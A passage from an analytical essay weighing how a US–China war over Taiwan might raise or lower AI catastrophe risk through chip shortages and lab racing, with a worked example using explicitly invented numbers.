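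A failed invasion would probably leave the United States with the largest lead. Greitens and colleagues expect a major war to split the world economy into an American bloc, a smaller Chinese one and a group of countries trying to trade with both. China would have few foreign chips and a damaged military. A confident American government could use its lead to let labs test their models properly. But Chinese leaders might also see AI as their last chance to reverse the defeat, and take risks they had avoided. If the defeat destabilized the regime, as a note in ChinaTalk suggests it might, nobody could be sure who controlled China's labs and their models.

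In a frozen conflict, the shooting stops but nobody settles Taiwan's status. Intact fabs could restart, although investors would prefer to build new ones elsewhere. Both governments would have a reason to keep their emergency powers because fighting could resume. The Korean War is a discouraging precedent. The fighting ended in 1953 with an armistice but no peace treaty, and American presidents still use the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed for that war. Controls on AI labs might last just as long.

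### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that without a war there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe. A war multiplies the risk by 1.4 because of harsher racing, and by 0.8 because the chip shortage gives people more time to make AI safe. The risk becomes

20% × 1.4 × 0.8 = 22.4%

so the war makes things slightly worse. If the useful delay is longer and the second factor is 0.6, the risk is 16.8%, and the war makes things better.

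The result here depends mainly on how much the delay is assumed to help. With a racing factor of 1.4, the war lowers the risk only if the delay factor is below 1 / 1.4, or about 0.71, which means the delay must cut the risk by more than about 29%. A long delay wouldn't lower the risk if labs spent it on capabilities research.

| Case | Racing factor | Delay factor | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
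| No war | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| Quarantine of a few weeks | 1.2 | 1 | 24% |
| War with a short useful delay | 1.4 | 0.8 | 22.4% |
| War with a longer useful delay | 1.4 | 0.6 | 16.8% |
| Longer useful delay but harsher racing | 1.7 | 0.6 | 20.4% |
| War after AI has taken over AI research | 1.4 | 0.95 | 26.6% |

The calculation treats racing and delay as independent, which they probably aren't. Destroying the fabs prolongs the shortage but also makes the war more bitter, so a long delay would usually come with harsher racing. Raising the racing factor from 1.4 to 1.7 would cancel the benefit of the longer delay. Harsher racing could also make the delay less useful. If governments moved the labs' work into secret military projects and stopped most safety research, the delay factor would go back toward 1. If it reached 1 with a racing factor of 1.7, the risk would be 34%.

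The factors could also improve together. After a failed invasion, China might be so far behind that American labs would feel little pressure to hurry. A racing factor of 1.2 and a delay factor of 0.6 would cut the risk to 14.4%.

Multiplying probabilities also fails when the starting risk is high, because the result can exceed 100%. An 80% risk multiplied by 1.4, for example, gives 112%. Multiplying the odds avoids this. A risk of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and multiplying those by the original factors of 1.4 and 0.8 gives 4.48 to 1, or about 82%.
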